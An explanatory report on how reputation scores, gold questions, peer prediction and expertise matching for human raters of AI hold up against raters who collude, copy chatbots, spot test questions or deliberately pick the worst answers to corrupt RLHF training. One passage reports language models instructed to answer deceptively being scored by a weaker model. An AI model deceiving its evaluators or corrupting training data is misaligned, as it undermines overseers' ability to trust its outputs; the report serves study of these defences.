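# How well reputation scores and expertise matching for human raters of AI hold up against strategic raters

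## How human judgments of AI output are assigned and weighted

Companies that build AI language models pay people to judge what the models write. A rater, also called an annotator, labeler or crowd worker, is a person who judges AI output or other people's contributions, for pay or as a volunteer. Raters' judgments help to train the next version of a model and to decide whether a model, or a single answer, is good enough to use. A company with thousands of raters may trust some more than others because of their record, send hard questions to specialists, or use rules to mix raters so that no small group decides alone. These schemes assume that raters try to report what they believe. A strategic rater instead chooses reports to serve a personal goal, such as higher pay, access to better work or influence over the model.

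*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media article, reports that OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies. A contractor summarizes in one sentence what the user wanted, then compares four replies and rates each from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve), according to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*. The work reportedly pays more than $50 an hour. The contractors flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy, and one complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*.

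### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard method for improving a model with such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow requests. Second, they collect many preference comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Third, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

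The reward model learns through a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) gives the loss for each comparison as −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which training reduces by adjusting the reward model's scores. Suppose the model scores A two points above B, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 that a rater prefers A. If a rater picks A, the loss is 0.13 and the scores hardly change. If a rater picks B, the loss is 2.13 and training adjusts the scores about seven times as strongly. Surprising reports therefore affect training most, and the formula doesn't distinguish well-founded dissent from false reports. The reward model also scores answers that no rater has seen,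 so a bias in the reports can spread well beyond the pairs that people compared.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly from the compared pairs. The raters' choices matter just as much in this method. RLHF is only one part of training today. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers train on the result of the check. According to Lambert, model-written data has replaced human data where models are more reliable than people, but people remain essential at the limits of what models can do and for establishing which answers are correct. Leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

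Other people check raters' judgments before they become training data. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported on projects that can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the others' work. Their instructions, set out in an internal document, are to look for raters who secretly use AI, judge the overall pattern of a rater's work, and not reveal what raised their suspicion. Researchers then filter the judgments they receive. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), they discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Reviewers have their own errors and incentives, so adding a layer of review means their trustworthiness must be assessed too.

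### Why it matters who judges

Hiring whoever is available and taking a majority vote no longer works well for checking facts in AI output. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people recruited online check 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote over an average of 5.5 ratings raised this to 80.6%. An AI rater with a search engine reached 87.7%. Sending people the sentences where the AI rater's confidence was lowest raised the combined accuracy to 89.3%.

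Letting people question a model does not by itself make them as accurate as the model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions on medicine, law and the grammar of an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after questioning a 2023 OpenAI model, which scored 75% without them. They mostly moved towards the model's answer, though less strongly when it was wrong. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results and concluded that participants' own knowledge had probably contributed to its success, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

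Non-expert feedback can also help. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), it improved how well an AI system captured what people wanted from a website, though expert feedback improved it further. But many reward models already outperform non-expert raters, as *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) points out, so only the best human judgments can improve them. People qualified to judge long texts are also hard to hire. When fewer people can judge a task, each of their reports counts for more, so a strategic rater among them can gain more.

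### Three kinds of scheme

Suppose a company wants to vet 200 AI answers to medical questions, fifty each on heart disease, pregnancy, skin conditions and drug interactions. It has twenty raters, with five specialists in each subject. Every answer gets five verdicts of "acceptable" or "not acceptable", so each rater gives fifty.

Under a reputation scheme, the company picks five raters at random for each answer and weights their verdicts by reputation score. This score is based on a rater's past work and is used to set their later access, pay or voting weight. The verdict of a rater with an excellent record might count three times, and everyone else's once.

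Under expertise matching, the company assigns each task to the raters it judges most competent in the subject. The five heart specialists judge all fifty heart answers, the five skin specialists judge all fifty skin answers, and all verdicts count equally.

A balancing rule controls the mix of raters behind a decision. It may use random assignment, quotas, load limits or required agreement across viewpoints. In the simplest version, the company draws five raters at random for each answer, limits each rater to fifty answers and gives every verdict equal weight. A stricter version might accept an answer only if both specialists and non-specialists approve it.

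How raters are assigned matters even when they are all honest. If raters are right 90% of the time in their own subject and 70% outside it, and they err independently, a majority of five matched specialists gets about 2 of the 200 answers wrong, while panels drawn at random get about 20 wrong.

If three of the heart specialists agree on their verdicts in advance, expertise matching gives them a majority on every heart panel, so they decide all fifty heart answers. Under random assignment, all three land on the same panel less than 1% of the time, so they can expect to decide fewer than two answers outright, though they will also swing some others when an honest panel member errs. If the three have first earned triple weight under the reputation scheme, any two of them can outvote the other three members of a panel, and the number of answers they can expect to decide under random assignment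 rises to about 28.

Reputation weights already appear in research on AI training. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each rater's share of the reward model's loss by a reliability score based on the rater's consistency. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A report with a weight of 1 is taken at face value, one with a weight of 1/2 is ignored, and one with a weight below 1/2 is treated as evidence for the opposite answer.

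Estimating such weights is harder than applying them. In one preference dataset, the estimated reliability of raters averaged 0.646. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) traces the very low scores mainly to raters who had labelled only a few items, so a low score may just reflect a short record. *REALM* (2026) presents a method for learning one reliability score per rater without any known answers. The method ranked raters correctly in all fifteen tests, but on a task with only two options it gave a score of 0.28 to a rater whose true reliability was 0.9. This error is worrying because ordinary preference comparisons also have two options.

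### Four kinds of bad report

A report can be bad in four ways, which differ in what the rater believes and why they report something else.

A rater makes an honest error when they report a sincere belief that is mistaken or unstable. When ten participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study repeated their comparisons after three days, they preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 cases. Honest errors can also be systematic. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed scores that fifteen trained raters had given to summaries for OpenAI. Some raters were consistently harsh, others were lenient, and one kept to the middle of the scale. After correction for these habits, two models trained on human feedback rose to the top of the ranking, above summaries written by people. Better instructions, several ratings per item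 and statistical correction can reduce honest errors, but statistical correction works only if raters score enough of the same items to reveal their habits.

Low effort is a different problem because the rater has not formed a belief worth reporting. They click at random or paste the task into a chatbot. One contractor who lost the job for using AI told Cox, "I just needed a little boost." The company needs a way to detect or reward effort, such as reviewers or gold questions (tasks with known answers hidden among ordinary ones).

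A rater who misreports for pay or access forms a judgment but reports a different one. They may think answer B is better but choose A to protect their score, because they expect the reviewer to prefer A. Closer checking can make this worse, since it gives the rater more reason to guess what the reviewer wants. The defence has to be a payment rule that makes sincere reports the most profitable.

A rater may misreport to influence what the model becomes. Such a rater may accept lower pay to do this, so a bonus for accuracy is a weak deterrent. One anonymous contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose to sabotage training and sometimes chose at random. The defence against such raters is to limit how much any person or group can change the result.

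The same contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, given the hundreds of other people rating. That is a reasonable guess if there is only one saboteur. In a two-way vote, a rater who guesses at random in effect withdraws one vote. A rater who always picks the worse answer also adds a vote to the wrong side, which does twice the damage to the margin, but either effect is small in a large crowd. A constant saboteur is also easy to correct for once someone notices, because a weight below 1/2 reverses their reports. A rater who misreports only on a few chosen topics keeps a good record and is much harder to catch.

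Averaging more ratings reduces independent errors, but not the bias from a fixed share of raters who coordinate. Suppose 100 raters score an answer from 1 to 7, the honest average is 6, and each rater's independent error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the average is then 1.5/√100, or 0.15 points. If ten raters agree to give the answer a 1, the average drops by 0.5 points. With 10,000 raters, one in ten of them coordinating, the standard error falls to 0.015 points, but the average still drops by 0.5.

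Even honest raters do not err independently. If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from how the researchers settled ties, but much of it probably comes from sentences that most people misjudge in the same way.

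### Measuring robustness

Three quantities show how well a scheme holds up against strategic raters. The first is a rater's gain from misreporting, which is the expected payoff from their best misreport minus the expected payoff from an honest report. Payoff here covers money, saved effort, future access and influence over the model. A rule is strategyproof if this gain is never positive, whatever the other raters report.

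A scheme can also be judged by how many raters can misreport before its decisions change. Some research on RLHF takes this approach and assumes that an adversary has corrupted a fixed fraction of the data. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts this with the study of raters' incentives. A scheme may reach the same decisions when a tenth of its raters misreport but still give every rater a reason to misreport, in which case the fraction is likely to grow.

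The third is how much the defence reduces accuracy when all raters are honest. In the medical example, replacing matched panels with random ones cuts the number of answers that three colluding specialists decide outright from fifty to fewer than two, but adds about nineteen wrong verdicts in the ordinary case where nobody colludes.

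## Checking raters with test questions and with each other

A company can check its raters against answers it trusts, which cost money, or against one another, which costs almost nothing. But the second method can reward any shortcut that enough raters share.

### Gold questions and audits

A company can reuse gold questions, whose answers it already knows, across thousands of raters with little extra work. In an audit, a trusted reviewer judges an ordinary task again after a rater has finished it. Each audit takes expert time, but the company can audit any task, and one audit checks every rater who judged that task.

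A company learns little about a rater from a handful of gold questions. A rater who is wrong on 10% of tasks and answers ten gold questions gets them all right with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. A company that insists on a perfect record therefore loses about 65% of these raters, who may be the best it can hire. If it accepts seven out of ten, 99% of them pass, but so do 17% of raters who guess at random on two-option tasks. With a hundred gold questions and the same 70% bar, a random guesser passes about four times in 100,000.

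Gold questions cost money because someone has to establish the answers and raters are then paid for tasks that yield no new data. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) gives this expense as a reason to look for other checks.

A larger gold set also doesn't help with errors that fall outside it. If a rater misreports only on one drug, even a thousand gold questions won't reveal it unless one of them mentions that drug. Gold questions also can't catch a rater who shades their verdicts only on close calls, because a gold question needs an answer that careful people accept, and careful people disagree on close calls.

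### How a bonus changes the test

Companies can tie pay to raters' results on gold questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analysed what happens when raters know this. In their simplest model, a rater chooses what share θ of the tasks to judge carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. If careful judgment always gets a gold question right, the rater's accuracy on gold questions is (1 + θ)/2, so a rater who gets 10% of them wrong is tossing a coin on a fifth of the tasks. The company can't observe θ, so it estimates θ from n gold questions and adds a bonus to the base pay if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

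For a rater whose accuracy θ is fixed and safely above the bar, the risk of wrongly refusing the bonus shrinks exponentially as the number of gold questions n grows. But raters choose θ, and more questions let them choose a lower one and still be nearly sure of the bonus. If the bar is 70% correct, a rater facing ten gold questions needs an accuracy of about 90% to be 99% sure of the bonus. With a thousand questions, an accuracy of 73% makes the bonus nearly as certain, so a rater who wants only the bonus can put in much less effort.

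The company can respond by raising the bar to just below the effort it wants. Raters who put in exactly that effort will then sometimes miss the bonus by bad luck. Liu and colleagues proved that, under the best bonus test, this risk falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. If that rate held at small numbers, increasing the gold questions from ten to a hundred would cut the risk by a factor of about 4.5, and increasing them from ten to a thousand would cut it by a factor of about 17. The company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks at the same rate.

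The theorem assumes that raters dislike risk and that each extra bit of effort is harder for them than the last. It applies to all-or-nothing bonuses. Paying in proportion to average performance on the gold questions does better in theory, with a loss that shrinks at a rate of 1/n. Liu and colleagues still see an advantage in the bonus test, because a passing score gives the company clearer control over how much effort raters choose.

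The researchers draw two practical rules from the model. Gold questions should have answers that are known with certainty, and they should look like the other tasks, since raters who can spot them will save their effort for them. To find candidates cheaply, the researchers used a reward model and kept the comparisons on which it was most confident. On most of the six preference datasets, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference in over 90% of the comparisons in its most confident tenth.

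They tried the method on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each person chose the safer of two answers in nine tasks. They earned £1, plus a £0.50 bonus if they got both hidden test questions right. Half of them got real gold questions. The other half got the same questions with an added line telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. In the gold-question group, people who passed were right on 92.2% of the other tasks, and people who failed were right on 81.1%. In the attention-check group, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

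Real gold questions therefore separated careful from careless raters somewhat better, by 11 points rather than 7, though with 45 people in each half the difference could easily be chance. The experiment also can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered it. Selecting comparisons that are easy for a reward model has another weakness, which is that they are probably easy for a chatbot too, so a rater who pastes every task into a chatbot would tend to pass.

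### Raters who pool what they see

Raters can also recognize gold questions by sharing information about their tasks. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, studied a scheme in which colluding raters use a browser plug-in to send an anonymous fingerprint of each task they see to a shared server, which counts the fingerprints. The company reuses a small set of gold questions, so these turn up more often than ordinary ones, and the plug-in marks them.

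Under one commercial platform's default settings, a gold question can appear nearly ten times as often as an ordinary task. Suppose a job has 100 gold questions and 2,000 ordinary tasks that each need three verdicts. Every rater starts with a quiz of ten gold questions, then works through pages of nine ordinary tasks and one gold question. If each rater completes three pages, the job needs about 222 raters, and each gold question appears about 29 times, compared with three times for each ordinary task.

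Checco and colleagues tested the idea on the logs of two real jobs in which raters had labelled political texts. They simulated raters who answered only the marked questions with care and spent no time on the rest. The first job had 29,594 judgments from 336 raters, and an unusually high 12.4% of its questions were gold. When the researchers reduced either the gold questions or the judgments per task to levels closer to normal practice, the simulated raters finished in about a fifth of the original time once the server had gathered enough data. In the second job, where 4.3% of the questions were gold, the simulated raters took about half the original time, and their measured accuracy fell by four points. In both jobs, average accuracy stayed above 70%, the threshold below which the platform would have dismissed a rater.

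These simulations assume that every rater colludes. If only one in ten does, the server learns so slowly that the time saved is negligible.

Real people used the signals differently in an experiment where 244 raters from 46 countries decided whether customer reviews of clothes and shoes mentioned a problem with size or fit. One group worked normally, one saw every gold question marked, and one saw unreliable marks. People who saw reliable marks spent more time on the gold questions but the same time overall, and their average accuracy per page rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. They didn't neglect the unmarked questions. The group with unreliable marks worked much like the first group.

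That result is reassuring, but it comes from a setting with little temptation. The researchers supplied the plug-in, and the raters knew it was part of the task. People who install such a tool on their own are probably keener to save time. The experiment also did not show how many raters would install it.

The obvious remedy is a larger gold set, but it is expensive. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of a job. Showing the least-used gold questions first made no significant difference in their simulations. Automatically generating new gold questions would work if they differed enough from one another, which takes careful design. Timing checks could catch people who rush the ordinary tasks, but they would also wrongly flag some honest fast workers, and colluders could evade them by working on several tasks at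 once.

A company can also mark its test questions openly. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* studied this approach in jobs such as outlining objects in pictures, where a rater can always do a little more or a little less. Testing raters both at the start and at regular intervals sustained quality better than doing either alone, and warnings and bonuses improved it further. Visible tests can teach and remind raters, but they measure only how raters work when they know they are being tested.

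### Paying raters to agree

When no trusted answer exists, the simplest check, which researchers still use, is whether a rater agrees with the others. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes a project in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled Reddit posts by their stance on Brexit. All had approval rates of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks, yet several prolific workers labelled posts without reading them. The researchers removed anyone who agreed with the majority less than 25% of the time. They later accepted only workers who had labelled at least twenty posts and matched the majority on at least half.

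This filter catches people who answer at random, but it can miss people who always give the most common answer. Suppose that 80% of AI answers are safe and raters are right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of tasks. Two raters who always report "safe" without reading agree on 100%, so a bonus for agreement would pay them more than the honest raters.

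Rewarding raters for agreeing with each other can also penalize expertise. A pharmacist who spots a dangerous drug interaction that most raters overlook can expect the others to report "safe", and so has an incentive to report "safe" too.

*Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018) deals with identical answers by testing for them directly and setting the score to zero when everyone's reports look too uniform. A more general solution comes from Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh, who in 2013 proposed subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

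score = (agreement on the same task) − (agreement across different tasks).

The second term compares one rater's verdict on one task with another rater's verdict on an unrelated task. Honest raters in the example report "safe" 74% of the time, so across different tasks they agree with probability 0.74² + 0.26² = 0.615. Their score is 0.82 − 0.615 = 0.205. Raters who always report "safe" always agree, both on the same task and across different tasks, so they score 1 − 1 = 0.

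The correction works because lazy raters agree just as often on different tasks as on the same one. This isn't true of raters who use the same chatbot, because its verdicts depend on the task. Suppose two raters paste every task into a chatbot that is right 80% of the time and always gives them both the same verdict. They agree whenever they rate the same task, but the chatbot labels 68% of tasks "safe", so its verdicts on two different tasks match with probability only 0.68² + 0.32² = 0.565.

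| What both raters do | Agreement on the same task | Agreement across tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.205 |
| Always report "safe" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy the same chatbot | 1 | 0.565 | 0.435 |

The copiers earn more than twice as much as the honest raters, although their verdicts are wrong twice as often.

A single copier among honest raters agrees with an honest colleague on 74% of tasks and scores 0.154 after the correction, less than the 0.205 for honest work. But each new copier makes copying more attractive to the rest. In this example, copying scores higher than honest work once about 15% of a rater's colleagues use the same chatbot, even before counting the effort it saves. A company that starts with mostly honest raters could therefore end up with many copiers.

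### Peer prediction

The corrected score belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which score a rater by how their reports relate to other raters' reports. The name comes from a 2005 proposal by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser. In their method, the company turns each report into a forecast of what another rater will report. In the running example, the chance that a colleague reports "unsafe" is 65% if the rater judges the answer unsafe and 12% if the rater judges it safe, so the company treats the rater's report of "unsafe" or "safe" as a forecast of 65% or 12%. It pays for the forecast with a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to score highest by giving their true probability. If the colleague is honest, the rater therefore expects to earn the most by reporting honestly.

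This makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own behaviour if the others keep to theirs. This guarantee is much weaker than a strategyproof rule's, because it depends on what the others do. The company must also know the 65% and the 12% in advance.

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, avoids the need for that knowledge by asking each person two questions: what they think, and what share of the others will give each answer. It rewards accurate predictions, and it also rewards answers that turn out more common than people predicted. The second reward for an answer is

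log(actual share / typical predicted share).

If 30% of raters report "unsafe" and the typical prediction was 15%, the reward for reporting "unsafe" is log 2, or about 0.69. The reward for "safe", which 70% reported against a predicted 85%, is about −0.19. The pharmacist now has a reason to report the danger, since people who know about it tend to expect more "unsafe" reports than people who don't. Prelec's guarantee needs an unlimited number of raters, though later versions of the method work with as few as three.

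Correlated agreement extends the Dasgupta–Ghosh score to tasks with more than two answers. On a 7-point scale, a 6 from one rater and a 7 from another may still indicate that both saw the same quality. The method counts two reports, a and b, as agreeing if they occur together on the same task more often than chance, that is, if P(a, b) − P(a)P(b) is positive. It then subtracts agreement across different tasks, as before. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) set out the method and aimed to guarantee that honest reports earn at least as much as any others, and strictly more than reports that ignore the rater's own judgment.

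*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that Dasgupta and Ghosh's method has a dishonest equilibrium that pays exactly as well as honesty. When there are only two options, for example, every rater can swap "safe" and "unsafe" without changing who agrees with whom, so the scores stay the same. Raters who only want money are unlikely to do this, because it takes coordination and earns them nothing extra.

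### What people did when paid this way

Xi Alice Gao, Andrew Mao, Yiling Chen and Ryan Adams tested peer prediction on Mechanical Turk in 2014. Participants repeatedly played a simple game in which they received one of two signals and reported one of two answers. Some earned payments set by peer prediction, and others earned a fixed amount whatever they reported. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), the researchers described how the payments worked and showed the possible earnings, but left out the mathematics and the purpose.

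People with fixed pay had nothing to gain from a false report, and they mostly reported what they had seen. The others were truthful less often, because their payments gave them a reason to coordinate, and they settled on reports that ignored their signals.

Players in the game got their signal without effort, whereas real raters have to read the material, and fixed pay gives them an incentive to skip it. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope* also notes that a real company would tell raters that honest reporting pays, which the experimenters didn't do. The result is therefore good evidence that people can find the dishonest equilibria, but weaker evidence that fixed pay works better for real tasks.

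Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, list three other experiments in which participants did report truthfully. A 2020 experiment applied peer prediction to long-term forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* finds it unconvincing, partly because the Mechanical Turk participants in every group did worse than random guessing.

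### Why cheap shared signals defeat peer prediction

Gao and colleagues identified the general problem behind the chatbot example before chatbots were good enough to cause it. They considered students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, or glance at its length and count the grammatical mistakes. The second approach takes almost no effort and gives every student nearly the same impression. Earlier proofs that honest raters earn the most had assumed that each rater sees only the quality the company is asking about.

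The proofs fail without that assumption. Gao and colleagues considered scoring methods that use only the raters' reports, with no advance knowledge of how those reports should be distributed. They proved that for every such method there are situations in which all raters would be better off if everyone reported the low-effort impression. Under these methods, reports about quality and reports about grammar can be distinguished only by their statistical patterns. If the patterns are alike, both kinds of report earn the same, but the reports about grammar take no effort.

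A company can break the tie by checking some reports against a trusted judgment. Gao and colleagues compared two schemes that do this. One uses peer prediction for most tasks and audits a few. The other rewards a rater for matching the auditor on audited tasks and pays a fixed amount for everything else. The second scheme needed no more audits than any peer prediction method they examined, and it gave a stronger guarantee because honest effort was each rater's best choice whatever the others did.

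Peer prediction rewards raters for agreeing with each other. Once everyone relies on a shortcut, a rater who starts to read carefully spends more effort and also earns less, because they agree less with the others. Audits then have to make up for both losses, whereas with fixed pay for unaudited work they only have to make up for the effort.

The audit rate that this takes follows from a simple condition:

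audit rate × (expected reward for careful work − expected reward for the shortcut) ≥ cost of the extra effort.

Suppose auditors are always right and the company pays $1 per point of the corrected score, now measured against the auditor. A careful rater scores 0.256, one who copies the chatbot scores 0.192, and one who always reports "safe" scores 0. If careful judgment costs the rater five cents of effort per task, the company must audit about 20% of tasks to make it pay better than always reporting "safe", and about 78% to make it pay better than copying the chatbot. Doubling the reward would halve both rates. Audits still score the honest rater above the copier, whereas comparing raters with each other scored the copier higher.

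As the chatbot's accuracy approaches the rater's own, the required audit rate rises without limit. Gao and colleagues accept this because the organizer would have no reason to pay for careful work if the shortcut were just as informative.

Their comparison rests on two assumptions that may not hold for rating work done for AI companies. They assume that rewards cost nothing to give, which is reasonable for grades and points but not for wages, and that a rater uses the same strategy on every item. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a rater who judges 99% of the tasks carefully and misreports on one chosen topic, and random audits will rarely catch such a rater.

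Audits can also cover more raters than a trusted reviewer has time to check. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* arranges raters in layers. A supervisor checks the top layer, whose members check the next, and so on down. If the top layer has good reason to be honest, so does each layer below it. Gao and colleagues point out that the reasoning behind a closely related scheme for student grading works only if each person knows which layer they are in, so the organizer has to treat people differently from the start.

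### Replies that take chatbots into account

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose that the company also run a chatbot on the tasks. It then groups the tasks by the chatbot's answer and computes correlated agreement within each group, so a rater earns a score only for agreement with other raters that the chatbot's answers don't already explain.

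In the running example, suppose the company has the exact chatbot verdicts that the copiers used. Among the tasks the chatbot called "safe", copiers always report "safe", so they agree as often on the same task as across two different tasks, and they score 0. Honest raters still catch some of the same chatbot mistakes, and they score about 0.15. Honest raters therefore rank above copiers again, without the company paying for any audits.

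In practice, a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next, and the company may guess wrong about which chatbot its raters use. Zhang and colleagues tested five language models on judgments of toxic comments and on 10,461 preference comparisons. Even when the company and the copier used separate runs of the same model, the method could not remove all of the agreement between their answers. But as long as the company used the same model as the copier, two people still agreed with each other more than a copier agreed with a person. When it used a different model, the leftover agreement was often much higher.

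The protection depends on how raters cheat. Raters who work honestly score higher than those who copy the chatbot on some or all tasks and judge honestly on the rest. This guarantee does not cover raters who do the work and then combine their verdict with the chatbot's, for instance by reporting "toxic" if either verdict is "toxic". The researchers consider this unrealistic for people who only want to save effort, which seems right because these raters still have to do the reading. But a rater who wants to change the outcome may not mind the extra work.

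To measure detection, the researchers replaced some of the raters in the real data with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, and others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The researchers then measured how often each scoring method ranked an honest rater above a cheater, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On the preference comparisons, the new method reached 0.85, against 0.70 for ordinary correlated agreement and 0.65 for plain agreement. In the least favourable tenth of the simulated crowds, the new method reached 0.77, while ordinary correlated agreement fell to 0.43, which means it tended to rank cheaters above honest raters. On the three toxicity tasks, the new method gained at most two points over ordinary correlated agreement. The company rarely needed chatbot answers for every task, and half of them were usually enough to beat ordinary correlated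 agreement.

These figures assume that the original raters were honest, which nobody could check. They also come from old models. The method measures what people know beyond the chatbot, which shrinks as chatbots improve. If the chatbot in the running example were right 95% of the time instead of 80%, the honest raters' score would drop from 0.15 to about 0.05. A copier would still score 0, but the company would need many more tasks per rater to tell the two apart.

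*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) also applies peer prediction to language models themselves. Some models answer questions honestly and others deceptively, and peer prediction scores them with the help of a much smaller model. The scores separated honest from deceptive participants more sharply as the group grew. In groups of four, this separation held with one or two deceivers but became inconsistent with three. The deceptive models were instructed to deceive, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to pay. But it suggests that, as with human raters, comparisons between participants are least reliable when most of them are dishonest.

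A small group can still be the majority on one topic, like the three colluding heart specialists in the medical example. Suppose the verdicts they agree on are right 80% of the time. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh score, each colluder averages about 0.29 and each of the two honest specialists about 0.17, so the company would pay the colluders more and might drop the honest specialists. Running a chatbot on the same questions would not reveal the collusion, because the colluders' verdicts don't come from a chatbot. Auditing the heart answers would reveal it, provided the auditor is not one of the three.

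## Reputation scores and how raters exploit them

A company usually combines results from gold questions and audits into a reputation score rather than acting on a single failure. This gives raters a reason to work well while their score is rising. Once it is high, they can also exploit it, because the company trusts their work on tasks that nobody checks.

### Counting successes

The simplest score is an approval rate, the share of a rater's submitted tasks that customers have accepted. A running accuracy is the share of gold questions and audited tasks that the rater has answered correctly.

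A lifetime approval rate changes slowly once a rater has a long record. A rater with 1,000 approvals can then receive 20 rejections and still be above 98%, the minimum that the Brexit project set. After 10,000 approvals, a rater can receive 204.

The company can instead count only recent work. If it counts the latest 100 checks, three failures push a rater below 98%. But a short record is noisy, and a rater who is right on 95% of tasks will typically score between 93% and 97% by chance. Bad work also drops out of the record after another 100 checks.

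### Turning accuracy into voting weight

Probability theory can determine exactly how much more a rater with 95% accuracy should count than one with 70%, under three strong assumptions: "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely before anyone votes, a rater's probability p of being right is the same whichever answer is correct, and raters err independently.

A report of "safe" from this rater is then p/(1 − p) times as likely if the answer really is safe as if it is unsafe. For a rater with 95% accuracy, the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. Because raters err independently, the ratios for different raters multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

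ln(odds of "safe") = sum of ln(p/(1 − p)) over raters who report "safe" − the same sum over raters who report "unsafe".

The most accurate rule therefore gives each rater the log-odds weight, ln(p/(1 − p)), and picks the answer with the larger total. If one answer is more common to begin with, the company adds the logarithm of that answer's prior odds to its total.

| Rater's accuracy | Log-odds weight |
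|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

The weights rise steeply as accuracy approaches 100%, and a perfect record would get infinite weight. A common correction is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. A rater with 100 correct answers out of 100 then has a weight of ln 101, or 4.62, enough to outvote five raters with 70% accuracy. With 1,000 out of 1,000, the weight is 6.91, enough to outvote eight.

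### Estimating answers and reliability together

The log-odds rule needs to know each rater's accuracy, which normally takes gold questions or audits. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that needs neither. It estimates the correct answers and the raters' error rates together:

1. Take the majority verdict on each task as a first guess at the correct answer.
2. Compare each rater's reports with these guesses. Estimate how often the rater reports "unsafe" when the answer is unsafe, and how often when it is safe.
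3. Use these rates to calculate how probable each answer is on every task.
4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

Suppose 20% of AI answers are unsafe. After one round, a pharmacist appears to report "unsafe" on 90% of unsafe answers and 5% of safe ones. Two other raters appear to report "unsafe" on 60% of unsafe answers and 40% of safe ones. If the pharmacist reports "unsafe" on some task and the other two report "safe", the odds that the answer is unsafe are

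(0.2/0.8) × (0.9/0.05) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 2.

The answer is unsafe with probability 2/3, even though the majority called it safe. In the next round, this task counts mostly in the pharmacist's favour and against the other two. The method keeps separate error rates for safe and unsafe answers, so it can also detect a rater who reports "safe" almost regardless of the content.

### A score based on agreement

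Many companies want something simpler, such as one number per rater that a manager can inspect. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes such a system for price statistics. Raters see a product name from a shop receipt and decide whether it belongs in a category such as milk or beer. Each rater starts with a weight of 1, which rises by 0.1 when they vote with the weighted consensus and falls by 0.1 when they vote against it, staying between 0 and 2.

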